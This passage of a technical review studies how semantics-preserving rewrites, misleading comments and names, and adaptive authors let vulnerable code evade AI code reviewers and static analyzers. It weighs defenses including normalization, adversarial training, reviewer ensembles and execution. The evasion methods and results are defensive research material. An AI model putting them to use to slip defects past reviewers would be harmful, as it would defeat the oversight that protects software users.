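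The difference probably arises because a synthetic rewriting often leaves a recognizable pattern with an obvious way to undo it. A refactored codebase looks like any other, and nothing in it shows which of many reasonable arrangements it had before. No arrangement is clearly best for the agent, either. In the test of reversed refactorings by Zhu and colleagues, moving shared code back into the places that use it cut success from 50% to 8.3%, and a normalizer might well include that step. The test was small, but it is a reason not to restructure code on the assumption that a uniform structure is easier to analyze.

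### When normalization is worth using

Normalization is most useful when a deterministic tool can undo the rewritings that concern the team and the team can train its model on the standard form. A small detector that judges single functions fits both conditions well. A team using a commercial agent that reads whole repositories would do better to start with mild steps, such as uniform formatting, because replacing names throughout a repository would remove the words the agent searches for, and the code would no longer match the names in issue reports and documentation.

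Normalization requires a separate normalizer for each programming language, maintenance as the languages change, and a way to link the normalized code back to the original lines. It may also reduce recall on ordinary code, which is harder to predict. In an invented example, a reviewer without normalization catches 80 of 100 defects in their original form, but semantics-preserving changes hide 30% of those, leaving 56. With normalization, it catches only 72 in their original form, but the changes hide just 5% of those, leaving about 68. If a share q of the defects arrives in changed form, the reviewer catches 80 − 24q defects without normalization and 72 − 3.6q with it. Normalization therefore increases the number caught only when q exceeds 8/20.4, or about 39%.

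Few projects face that much deliberate rewriting, although a team might accept a lower threshold if it expects deliberately hidden defects to do more harm than accidental ones. Reviewing both versions and accepting a finding from either would catch at least 80 of the defects in their original form and 68 in rewritten form, but it would require a second review and produce more false alarms.

An evaluator can check a normalizer in two ways without running a reviewer. The first is to apply rewrites that the normalizer's designers did not use and count how often N(T(P)) and N(P) are the same text. If the normalizer is a language model, it helps to run the same code through it twice first, because the two outputs may differ. The second is to normalize pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and look for pairs that receive the same standard form. In those pairs, the normalizer has removed the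 difference between the vulnerable and repaired code, so a reviewer that reads only the standard form cannot tell which version it came from.

Subtler losses show up only in the reviewer's verdicts. The evaluator should run the reviewer on original and normalized versions of code that nobody has rewritten, including repaired functions, and use McNemar's test to compare how many correct verdicts normalization loses and gains. The evaluator should also break down the results by kind of defect, because a step may harm detection of only one kind. For instance, simplification might hide timing flaws, and placeholder names might hide a mix-up between two variables that the original names made obvious. If recall falls for one kind of defect, or false alarms rise, switching off one step at a time will show which step is responsible.

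## Training reviewers on rewritten code

Training on rewritten code teaches a model to give the same verdict despite differences in style, whereas normalization removes those differences before the model reads the code. In published tests, this training works well against the kinds of rewriting the model trained on but much less well against other kinds. When Sun and colleagues searched for new edits against a retrained detector, those edits still hid 96% of the defects it had caught.

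### Random and worst-case rewritings

Data augmentation adds randomly rewritten copies of each example to the training set and gives them the same label as the original. Adversarial training looks for the rewriting that misleads the model most at that moment and trains the model on it. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, express this goal as a formula. In simplified notation, it is

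min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_T L(θ, T(x), y) ].

Here x is a piece of code from the training set, y is its correct label, and T is one of the permitted rewritings. The loss L measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about the rewritten code T(x). The label is still y because T does not change what the code does. The maximum selects the rewriting with the largest loss, and E averages that loss over the training examples. Training adjusts θ to make this average as small as possible. Augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over random rewritings.

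The difference between augmentation and adversarial training matters when only a few rewritings cause trouble. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 90% under nine rewritings of a function and 10% under a tenth. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, the nine easy rewritings each have a loss of about 0.11 and the hard one has a loss of 2.30. The average is only 0.33, so under augmentation the detector appears to handle the function well, and training draws the hard rewriting only one time in ten. Adversarial training uses the hard rewriting, with its loss of 2.30, every time.

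### Why the search is expensive

Whenever the model's weights change, the search for the rewrite that raises its loss the most has to start again for each example. For images, an algorithm can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Code can't be changed in such small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two variable names.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. Eight kinds of rewriting give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible five-step sequences, not counting the choice of new names. A vocabulary of 10,000 names gives about a trillion ways to rename a function's three parameters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast method to solve it exactly in every case.

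Rewriting tools work on a program's syntax tree, while many models read a sequence of tokens, so training has to keep converting between the two. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided this repeated conversion by preparing the rewritten versions in advance, each with one blank for a name or a piece of text. During training, they only had to choose what went in the blank. They also trained on single rewritings instead of sequences of them.

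These shortcuts find a bad rewriting but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss that training reduces may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. A model can therefore look robust simply because the search was weak.

### Early defenses

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, compared several defenses for a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body. The attacks either renamed one variable or added one that the method never used. The table shows how often a correct prediction survived an attempt to change it to any other answer:

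| Defense | F1 on unaltered code | Survived renaming | Survived an added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Training without variable names | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |

Outlier detection requires no retraining. It looks for a variable name that seems out of place and masks it before the model reads the code. Yefet and colleagues report that this reduces F1 by 2.18%, although their table implies 2.08%. They set the detection threshold to balance protection and accuracy, since a stricter one would also mask more legitimate names. The method doesn't protect against structural changes, and it may miss a misleading name that fits its surroundings.

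Adversarial training used both original and altered code throughout, and took about three times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial fine-tuning, a single final pass over only altered code, lost much more accuracy and protected few predictions. How a team combines original and altered code can therefore matter as much as whether it uses altered code at all.

The table probably overstates how much retraining reduces performance. The undefended model scores 100 because Yefet and colleagues kept only the methods it had named correctly, which puts any other model at a disadvantage. Models they retrained with smaller vocabularies and no defense scored between 92.7 and 99.0.

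Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same task to compare augmentation with adversarial training. They applied eight kinds of rewriting to four collections of Java and Python code. One of their models, seq2seq, reads code as a sequence of tokens, and the other, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree. These are the average gains in F1 over ordinary training when a search picked the most harmful single rewriting it could find:

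| Training method | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with random rewritings | +3.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Most harmful kind of rewriting, with random names and text | +10.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Most harmful kind, with names and text chosen to do harm | +13.9 points | +5.9 points |

Full adversarial training helped both code2seq and seq2seq, while augmentation did not help code2seq. For seq2seq, about three-quarters of the gain came without the computationally intensive search for harmful names and text. Part of the gain was a general improvement in performance rather than robustness. On one Java collection, adversarial training raised seq2seq's F1 by 15.6 points under attack and by 5.5 points on unaltered code.

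Training on single rewritings also protected the models against sequences of five. On the same Java collection, such sequences cut the ordinary seq2seq model's F1 from 32.3 to 9.8, but the adversarially trained model's F1 fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. The sequences combined the same eight kinds of rewriting used in training, so the experiment does not show whether the protection extends to unfamiliar kinds.

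### Whether robustness carries over to new rewritings

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, calls adversarial training an effective defense. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), another review, treats it as the main defense but warns that a model trained this way may do worse on ordinary code and fail to resist new attack strategies.

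Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested the second concern directly. They took six small detectors and 11 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming parameters, reordering them, or adding comments. For each kind, they trained a copy of every detector on code rewritten in that way, then tested it on code rewritten in the same way and in each of the other ways. They did this on two datasets, CodeXGLUE and VulDeePecker, and compared the scores with those of ordinary detectors on unaltered code:

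| Training code | Test code | Accuracy on CodeXGLUE | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rewritten | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Rewritten in the same way as the test code | Rewritten | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Rewritten in a different way | Rewritten | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

When the training and test code were rewritten in the same way, augmentation restored an average of 69.0% of the detectors' lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. When they were rewritten in different ways, the loss was 30.2% and 77.5% larger, respectively, than with no augmentation. The 77.5% figure exaggerates the effect because it weights every detector's percentage increase equally, including one whose loss more than tripled but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The average F1 loss grew by about 37%. Augmentation with one kind of rewriting therefore gave no general protection,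 and the detectors seem to have learned the traces that rewriting leaves in code.

Training on more varied rewritings helps somewhat. When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on a random mixture of rewritings, leaving out only the kind used in the test, the detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy. The researchers expected this because several of their rewritings resemble one another. To test how a reviewer handles new kinds of rewriting, an evaluator should therefore leave a whole family out of training, such as every rewriting that adds comments, not just one member.

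Pre-training can also make a model's verdicts more stable, as it seems to have done for UniXcoder under the four rewritings used by Li, Qi and colleagues. But the benefit may be just as narrow. In Risse and Böhme's test on CodeXGLUE, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points, more than any of the other five models, and adding a simple comment affected it far more than the rest.

Research on a different task, recognizing AI-written code after someone has edited it, also supports training on varied rewritings. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples generated by each of four attack methods and tested them on examples from all four. Accuracy was generally highest when the training and test examples came from the same method. Training on examples that mixed renaming with structural changes gave the broadest protection.

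Besides giving stable verdicts, a reviewer must tell vulnerable code from sound code. Risse and Böhme tested this ability with about 13,100 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Detectors with an average accuracy of 65.7% on the standard test scored 43.4% on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on such pairs raised accuracy on them to 59.8% but lowered accuracy on the standard test to 55.9%. Some of the measured errors may come from wrong labels, since a manual check of 100 functions labeled vulnerable confirmed only 68. A training set should still contain repaired functions, both original and rewritten, so that the model learns which small changes matter and which do not.

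Augmentation can also improve detectors' ordinary performance, as *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) found with a combination of refactored and newly generated vulnerable functions. A team that sees such an improvement still has to test robustness separately.

### Retesting against an adaptive author

The most encouraging recent result comes from a detector that turns code into a graph of linked tokens. Rath, Qi and colleagues (*NATGVD*, 2025) rewrote 360 vulnerable functions that the detector had caught, producing 24,835 new examples, and added these to its training set in stages. When 85% of them had been added, evasion had fallen from 47.5% to 7.5%, and the training set had nearly doubled, from 21,854 to 42,963 examples.

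However, the test set contained only 40 functions, so the rates correspond to 19 evasions before training and 3 after. Rath and colleagues also used the same families of rewriting for training and testing, and chose the 85% mixture based on its result on the test functions. Every added example was vulnerable, so the detector may have learned to treat signs of rewriting as evidence of a vulnerability. The false alarm rate on rewritten code without vulnerabilities would show whether this happened, but they don't report it for the retrained detector.

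Sun and colleagues ran a harder test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five kinds of edit in their study, then optimized new edits against the retrained model. The results were uneven:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unedited code | 31.04% | 24.72% |
| Evasion through comments | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Evasion through renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
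| Complete resistance | 0.13% | 3.88% |

Training nearly eliminated some forms of evasion, but evasion through renaming more than doubled, rising by 46 points. That is far larger than the variation of about 11 points that Sun and colleagues saw when they repeated the renaming test on this model before training. A model that has learned to ignore added text may give more weight to names, but a single training run cannot establish that explanation, and another run might leave the model vulnerable to a different kind of change.

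Complete resistance rose thirtyfold, but from a very low base. In absolute terms, the original model caught 1,552 of the 5,000 vulnerable functions and still flagged 2 of them under every tested edit. The retrained model caught about 1,236 and still flagged about 48. Retraining therefore lost more than 300 detections on unedited code and gained about 46 that no tested edit could hide. That is a poor tradeoff for a team whose contributors are mostly honest, and it offers little protection against a dishonest one.

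The defense might have looked much better if Sun and colleagues had only replayed their old edits. Suppose a code author finds rewritings that hide 40 of the 100 defects a detector catches. The team retrains the detector, which still catches all 100 in their original form, and tests it on the same 40 rewritings. It misses only 4, so evasion seems to have fallen from 40% to 4%. But the code author chose those 40 because the old detector missed them, and the retrained one has different weaknesses. If a new search finds rewritings that hide 37 defects from the retrained detector, evasion has fallen by only 3 percentage points.

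The evaluation by Yin and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. In their comparison of attack methods, the test sets contained only examples that had already misled the original model, so its accuracy on them was 0%. Almost any change to the model would have improved on this. Their comparison between retrained models is still informative, but the size of the gain over the original is weak evidence of how the retrained models would perform against a new attack.

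An evaluator can estimate the false part of such a gain by retraining a second copy of the detector on ordinary code, from a different random starting point. If this control also catches 25 of the 40 replayed defects, most of the apparent improvement did not come from adversarial training.

Even with the control, the evaluator should run a new search against the finished detector. This search should have at least as large a budget as the original and use what the author could know about the defense. It should also include kinds of rewriting that were left out of training, because an adaptive author has no reason to use only the kinds that were included. The evaluator should then measure recall and false alarms again, since retraining may have changed both.

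### Training current models

Most of these results come from small or older models. A literature search found no published test of adversarial training for a leading commercial model that reviews rewritten code, though two projects from 2026 come close.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) trained groups of attacking and defending models together, so that each side kept facing new opponents. The resulting 7-billion-parameter detector reached a balanced accuracy of 87.0% on new scenarios from the application used in training, against 71.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training. On four unfamiliar applications, the detector scored 64.8% and Opus 60.4%, so the detector's lead shrank from 15.8 points to 4.4. It still scored 5.5 points higher on those applications than a model with ordinary security fine-tuning. The test varied the application and not the style of the code, but the pattern resembles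 Risse and Böhme's result in that much of what the model learned was specific to its training material.

OpenAI has applied adversarial training on a far larger scale to a different threat. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that helped train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, in which an outsider uses text to try to give the model instructions. They argue that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks and remain open to adaptive ones. They therefore trained the attacker alongside a varied group of defenders, so it had to find new attacks as the defenders improved. A defender earned its reward for resisting the attack while still completing its original task, which discouraged it from refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues report high robustness for GPT-5.6 but call the problem "far from solved".

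This shows that adversarial training is feasible for a leading model, but not that resistance to injected instructions helps with rewritten code. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42% of its successes under everyday refactoring. Without a version of the model that skipped adversarial training, it is impossible to tell whether the training reduced that loss.

Code review has an advantage for this kind of training: a working exploit can show whether a defect survived. *CyberDual* proposes training reviewers on attacks that got past review, with the exploit's result as the reward, but has not yet tested this. It notes that the training would also need harmless changes, so that a reviewer isn't rewarded for rejecting everything.

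## Combining several reviewers

A second reviewer usually catches some of the defects the first one misses, but fewer than it would if their misses were independent, because models tend to fail on the same code. It also adds false alarms. The net benefit depends on how a team combines the verdicts and how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap.

### Voting rules

A team can block a change if any reviewer objects, if most do, or only if all do. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of defects and wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough, a defect gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But the team also blocks 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of sound changes.

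| When the team blocks a change | Defects missed | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer objects (no combination) | 20% | 5% |
| Any of the three objects | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 48.8% | 0.01% |

A majority vote lowers both error rates here, but it reduces misses only while each reviewer catches more than half of the defects. If rewriting the code raised every reviewer's miss rate to 60%, a majority vote would miss 64.8% of defects, while blocking a change whenever any reviewer objects would miss 21.6%.

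A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A code review team can act on a correct objection from a single reviewer by blocking a change whenever any reviewer objects, but then it also has to deal with all the mistaken objections.

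Rath and colleagues combined three graph-based detectors by majority vote. They report an evasion rate of 16.9% for the vote, compared with 33.3% for Devign alone, 53.0% for ReVeal and 36.0% for ReGVD. But the vote raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone, and its precision was 6.6% lower. The other two detectors could outvote ReGVD when they made the same mistake.

The drop in evasion may also be smaller than it looks. If the three detectors failed independently at their individual rates, a majority would fail about 36% of the time, no better than ReGVD alone. The reported figures probably measure different things. For a single detector, a function counts as evading if any of its rewritten versions gets through. The researchers tested the vote on 13,870 rewritten versions, each of which had misled at least one detector. If the reported 16.9% is a share of those versions, an author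 who could try several versions of each function would succeed more often than that.

### Shared blind spots

If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the defects, the share that both miss is m₁m₂ + c, where c is the covariance of their misses. c is zero if their misses are independent and positive if the same defects are hard for both.

In *CyberDual*, Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of the planted defects and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have missed about 1.3% of the defects (0.143 × 0.092). But GPT-6-Sol caught only 69% of the defects that Sonnet 5 missed, compared with 91% of all defects, so they both missed about 4.4% (31% of 14.3%), more than three times the independent figure. With Opus 4.8 as a third reviewer, 28 of the 1,088 defects (2.6%) got past all three, compared with the one or two expected if their mistakes were independent.

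Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol together would have missed about half as many defects as GPT-6-Sol alone. This is the fairest comparison because a team using Sonnet 5 could switch to GPT-6-Sol, the better reviewer, instead of paying for both.

Some of the overlap arises because certain tasks were hard for every reviewer. The defects came from three kinds of task, and on the easiest kind Sonnet 5 missed 2.3% of defects and GPT-6-Sol missed none. If their mistakes had been independent within each kind, the two reviewers would both have missed about 2.1% of all defects. They both missed 4.4%, because they tended to miss the same defects even within one kind of task.

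The overlap in what reviewers missed also varied with the task. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. On single changes that resembled real bug fixes, kappa was 0.69 for the misses of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both made by Anthropic. On long series of commits, it was at most 0.24 for any pair of reviewers. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 caught only about 28% of what Sonnet 5 missed on the bug fixes, but at least two-thirds on the commit series. So a second model from the same company can add little on one kind of change and still be useful on another.

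In a separate test, *CyberDual* used the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Of 106 planted defects, Sonnet 5 missed 13, GPT-6-Sol missed 21, and both missed 7. If their misses were independent, the expected number missed by both would be between two and three. GPT-6-Sol caught only 6 of the 13 defects that Sonnet 5 missed. The sample is too small to establish that the overlap was really greater on this code, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 69% applies to other code.

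The researchers did not report false alarm rates, so it is unknown how many false alarms a second reviewer would add. They also ran each reviewer separately, and a pipeline that combined two would need a way to choose between their repairs. In 79% of its misses, GPT-6-Sol changed the wrong code and left the exploit working. A team that blocked every rejected change, instead of merging the reviewer's repair, would probably have stopped many of these defects, but it might also have blocked many sound changes.

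### Whether different vendors make different mistakes

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, they calculate an effective number of independent models:

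n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) had an average correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. By the same formula, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol in *CyberDual*, with a correlation of about 0.31, are equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers.

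Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made the most similar errors, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

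Low correlation alone does not make a majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number describes how precisely a group of models estimates an average, and it does not predict how accurately they vote.

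### A second pass by the same model

The easiest way to add a second reviewer is to run the first one again and block the change if either run objects. The second run can catch only defects that the first missed by chance. If each run independently has a 20% chance of missing a given defect, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if the reviewer always misses the same fifth of the defects, the second run catches no additional defects.

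Sun and colleagues found that varying the temperature changed GPT-4o's evasion rate by only 1.8 points. This suggests that most of the misses were systematic and that repeating the review would have caught few of them.

A second pass is more likely to catch what the first missed if it uses a different version of the code, as in Thornton's double review with and without comments. This recovered 20 of 57 misses from a single review of code with deceptive comments. Reviewing only the version without comments recovered 17, so most of the recovery came from removing the comments. Keeping both passes helped because it lost fewer other detections. Thornton recommends two passes only for critical code, such as authentication, cryptography and payments.

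### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, a tool makes several copies of the code, alters each at random without changing its behavior, and takes a vote of the model's verdicts on them. If one misleading detail makes the model miss a defect, some copies may no longer contain that detail.

Sun and colleagues used five copies with up to two random renamings in each, and a majority vote. They tested this only against evasion through renaming:

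| Model | Evasion without smoothing | Evasion with smoothing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% | 8.9 points |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% | 2.7 points |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% | 1.6 points |

These gains are small for five times as many model calls, and the majority vote may be part of the reason. Suppose a single misleading name hides a defect, and the name has a 30% chance of being replaced in each copy. It will be replaced in at least three of the five copies only 16% of the time, so the majority will usually still be wrong. It will be replaced in at least one copy 83% of the time, so blocking the code after any objection would catch many more of these defects, but it would also give the model five chances to raise a false alarm on every sound function.

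Renaming more identifiers would remove the misleading name more often, but it would also remove informative names. If the tool renamed everything in every copy, the result would be close to normalization, and the vote would add little.

### Authors who adapt to the combination

Early research on image classifiers showed that combined weak defenses can still fail. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of manipulated images and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An adversary who knew about all three could still get past them. The adversary had to change the image 60% more than with no detectors, but people still could not see the change. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Two other combinations also failed, even though their designers had chosen parts to cover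 each other's weaknesses.

This result does not transfer directly to code, because a code edit has to leave a working program, while an image can change slightly in every pixel. But the underlying problem is the same, because an adaptive author can treat a fixed combination as one larger reviewer that still misses some cases. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tested also shared weaknesses, since edits optimized against one model often misled others.

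No one appears to have published a test of an adaptive author against several code reviewers at once. Gong and colleagues come closest. They took the 33 vulnerable changes that had got past an ordinary Sonnet 5 review and tried five other review strategies separately, each against an author who could revise the change for up to five rounds. Each strategy caught between 18 and 29 of the changes, and every change was caught by at least one strategy. One strategy gave the reviewer a working exploit, which a real reviewer would not have. The other four together caught 30 changes.

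A combined reviewer might catch more or fewer than 30. The author would have to satisfy all four strategies at once, which is harder, but would also get more objections to learn from. In the same study, authors succeeded in 19 of 159 cases when they saw only the verdict, and in 33 when they also saw where the problem was and why. The selection of cases also favors the alternatives, because all 33 changes had already passed the ordinary review. Even repeating that review might have caught some of them by chance.

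All five strategies and the ordinary review approved the genuine fixes for all 33 vulnerabilities, so none raised a false alarm. With only 33 fixes, though, the true rate of false alarms from at least one of these reviews could still be as high as about 9%. Finished repairs of known defects may also be easier to approve than everyday changes. The four realistic strategies together cost about $7.60 per change, compared with $0.36 for the ordinary review.

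### When a second reviewer is worth its cost

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 10 of them defective, a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 8 defects and raises about 50 false alarms. Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates reads the roughly 940 changes that the first one approved, and catches one of the two remaining defects. If its false alarms are independent of the first reviewer's, it also raises about 47 new ones. With invented costs of $1.50 per review and $25 of a developer's time per false alarm, catching the extra defect costs about $2,600.

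That cost may be worth paying for a widely used security library but not for an internal script. A team can lower it by sending only sensitive changes to the second reviewer. If 100 of the 1,000 changes are sensitive and contain half of the defects, the same calculation gives about $500 per extra defect. A majority vote can also save money, since a third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree.

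Before relying on a second reviewer, an evaluator should run both reviewers on the same confirmed defects, in original and rewritten form, and on the repaired versions. The evaluator should then measure what share of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches, and how many correct changes only the second one rejects. If both reviewers reject the same correct changes, the second adds few false alarms.

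The number of misses limits how precisely one can estimate the share that a second reviewer catches. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between voting methods, but at Sonnet 5's miss rate, 100 defects would yield only about 14 misses. With 300 defects, there would be about 43 misses, and an estimate that the second reviewer catches 69% of them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

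The evaluator should also run the first reviewer again on the defects it missed. If the rerun catches 40% of them and a different model catches 50%, the different model adds little beyond a second attempt by the first. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever either model changes, because the number of defects that both miss can grow even if their individual miss rates stay the same.

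## Adding program analysis, execution and stricter instructions

Reviewers that judge a change only by reading it tend to miss the same problems, so adding another kind of evidence may help more than adding another reader. Static analysis traces how data moves through a program, and execution shows what the program does on a given input. In an experiment by Gong and colleagues, 33 vulnerable changes got past ordinary review. Running a working exploit caught 29 of them, while strategies that a real reviewer could use caught 18 to 23.

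### Why evidence about behavior depends less on wording

A test that runs a program and checks its result gives the same answer for the original and any semantics-preserving rewrite, even if the names, comments or layout differ. Normalization provides this consistency only for rewrites that a tool can undo. But tests check a program only on the inputs that someone tries, and a reviewer that chooses inputs by reading misleading code may choose the wrong ones.

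Static analysis can cover many inputs at once because it doesn't run the program. A common security check follows data from where it enters the program, such as a web form, to an operation where it could do harm, such as a database command. The tool raises an alert if nothing along the way makes the data safe. Comments and variable names seldom affect this check, but the structure of the code can, because no tool has rules for every way of writing code. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) found in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that the analyzer CodeQL no longer detected 26.2% of 172 known vulnerable data paths after a language model saw the alerts and rewrote the code. It lost none when the same model only refactored the code. The disappearance of an alert therefore doesn't prove that the vulnerability was fixed.

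A review can use static analysis to select the code the model reads, to supply warnings for the model to check, or to block a merge until someone resolves each warning. The reviewer can also run the code itself, or the pipeline can run tests and give the reviewer the results.

### Selecting the code a model reads

This harmless function prints a greeting and calculates a bill:

```python
def bill(price, quantity, name):
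    greeting = "Thank you, " + name
    total = price * quantity
    if quantity >= 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    print(greeting)
    return total
```

To check the returned total, a model needs only the lines that affect it. Data flow leads back from `return total` to the two lines that set `total`. Control flow leads to the `if`, which decides whether the discount applies. Nothing leads to the greeting, so the relevant slice is shorter:

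```python
def bill(price, quantity, name):
    total = price * quantity
    if quantity >= 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

A code property graph makes such selection automatic. It combines a program's syntax tree with records of the order in which statements can run and of which statements depend on which others. Lekssays and colleagues use one in LLMxCPG, which works in four steps:

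1. A language model reads the code and writes a query that describes a suspicious path.
2. Joern, a static-analysis tool, searches the graph for paths that match the query.
3. Further queries find the variables on those paths and trace back to everything that affects the paths or the variables.
4. A second language model reads only this slice and labels it as vulnerable or safe.

In one example, the method reduced an 85-line function to 18 lines. Across four datasets, it removed 68% to 91% of the code on average, with the largest reduction on code from whole projects.

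The first step, writing the query, is the weak point. Security experts examined 25 queries from cases the detector had judged wrongly, and found that 18 targeted the wrong kind of weakness or missed necessary context. This left the second model little chance of judging correctly. Because a language model writes the query after reading the original text, rewriting the code could also change what the tool searches for. The robustness test did not cover this possibility, since it was run on finished slices. The detector's accuracy was also modest, at 63% on code from whole projects and 60% on vulnerabilities published in 2025, compared with 50% for guessing.

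A result from *CyberDual* suggests that selection could still help a stronger model. Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 planted defects twice, once within a full series of 50 to 199 commits and once with only the altered commits and the later ones that depended on them. It caught 80% of the defects in the full series and 90% in the shorter one. However, the researchers knew which commits to keep, and a real selection tool would sometimes discard the wrong ones.

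### Static-analysis warnings as hints

Thornton gave models static-analysis warnings, each with a defect type and a line number, and asked them to verify each one. The models therefore had a specific question to answer instead of an open search. With these hints, they detected 96.9% of defects, the best result among the four defenses in the study. They caught 27 of the 57 defects missed earlier (47%), and each review needed only one model call.

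The test favored the hints because static-analysis tools could detect every defect in the benchmark. The keyword scoring may also have favored them, since a model might get credit for merely repeating a warning. The test included no sound code, so it could not measure how often a false warning would lead a model to reject a good change.

On other code, static analysis finds far fewer defects. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working programs written by language models that failed a security test. Their warnings were barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), the analyzer Semgrep raised a security warning on 87 of 199 vulnerable changes, including 24 of the 35 with data-flow defects but none of the eight with race conditions.

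The value of hints depends heavily on this coverage. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of 100 defects, and hints recover 47% of the misses that the analyzer flags. If the analyzer flags every defect, the reviewer catches about nine more. If it flags 44%, the reviewer catches about four more, and if it flags 5%, less than one. This calculation assumes that the analyzer is as likely to flag the defects the reviewer misses as any others, which is optimistic.

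A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, but a model might treat it as an assurance. The models that Liu and Gao tested were less likely to challenge false assurances than false warnings, so it seems safer to tell the reviewer about a scan's warnings but not about clean results. Using the model to dismiss false warnings is also risky. In research that Liu and Gao cite, coding agents filtered out most of an analyzer's false warnings but could also suppress real vulnerabilities.

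### Running the code

*CyberDual* compared what agentic reviewers did when they missed a planted defect with what they did when they caught one. In each cell, the first figure is the share of missed reviews with that behavior, and the second is the share of caught reviews:

| Behavior | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote no test input | 60% / 27% | 74% / 65% | 52% / 15% |
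| Built or ran no code | 16% / 2% | 43% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Ran the project's test suite | 27% / 19% | 14% / 7% | 57% / 33% |

Of all the behaviors the researchers measured, writing a test input was most strongly associated with catching the defect. On changes that resembled real bug fixes, Opus 4.8 caught 94% of defects when it ran code and about 70% when it did not.

These are associations, and they may exaggerate the benefit of testing. A reviewer is more likely to write a test for a line it already suspects, so suspicion could explain both why it wrote the test and why it caught the bug. The associations remained after *CyberDual* controlled for the project and the author, but those controls cannot remove the effect of suspicion. An evaluator could measure the benefit directly by having the reviewer check the same changes with and without an instruction to write new tests.

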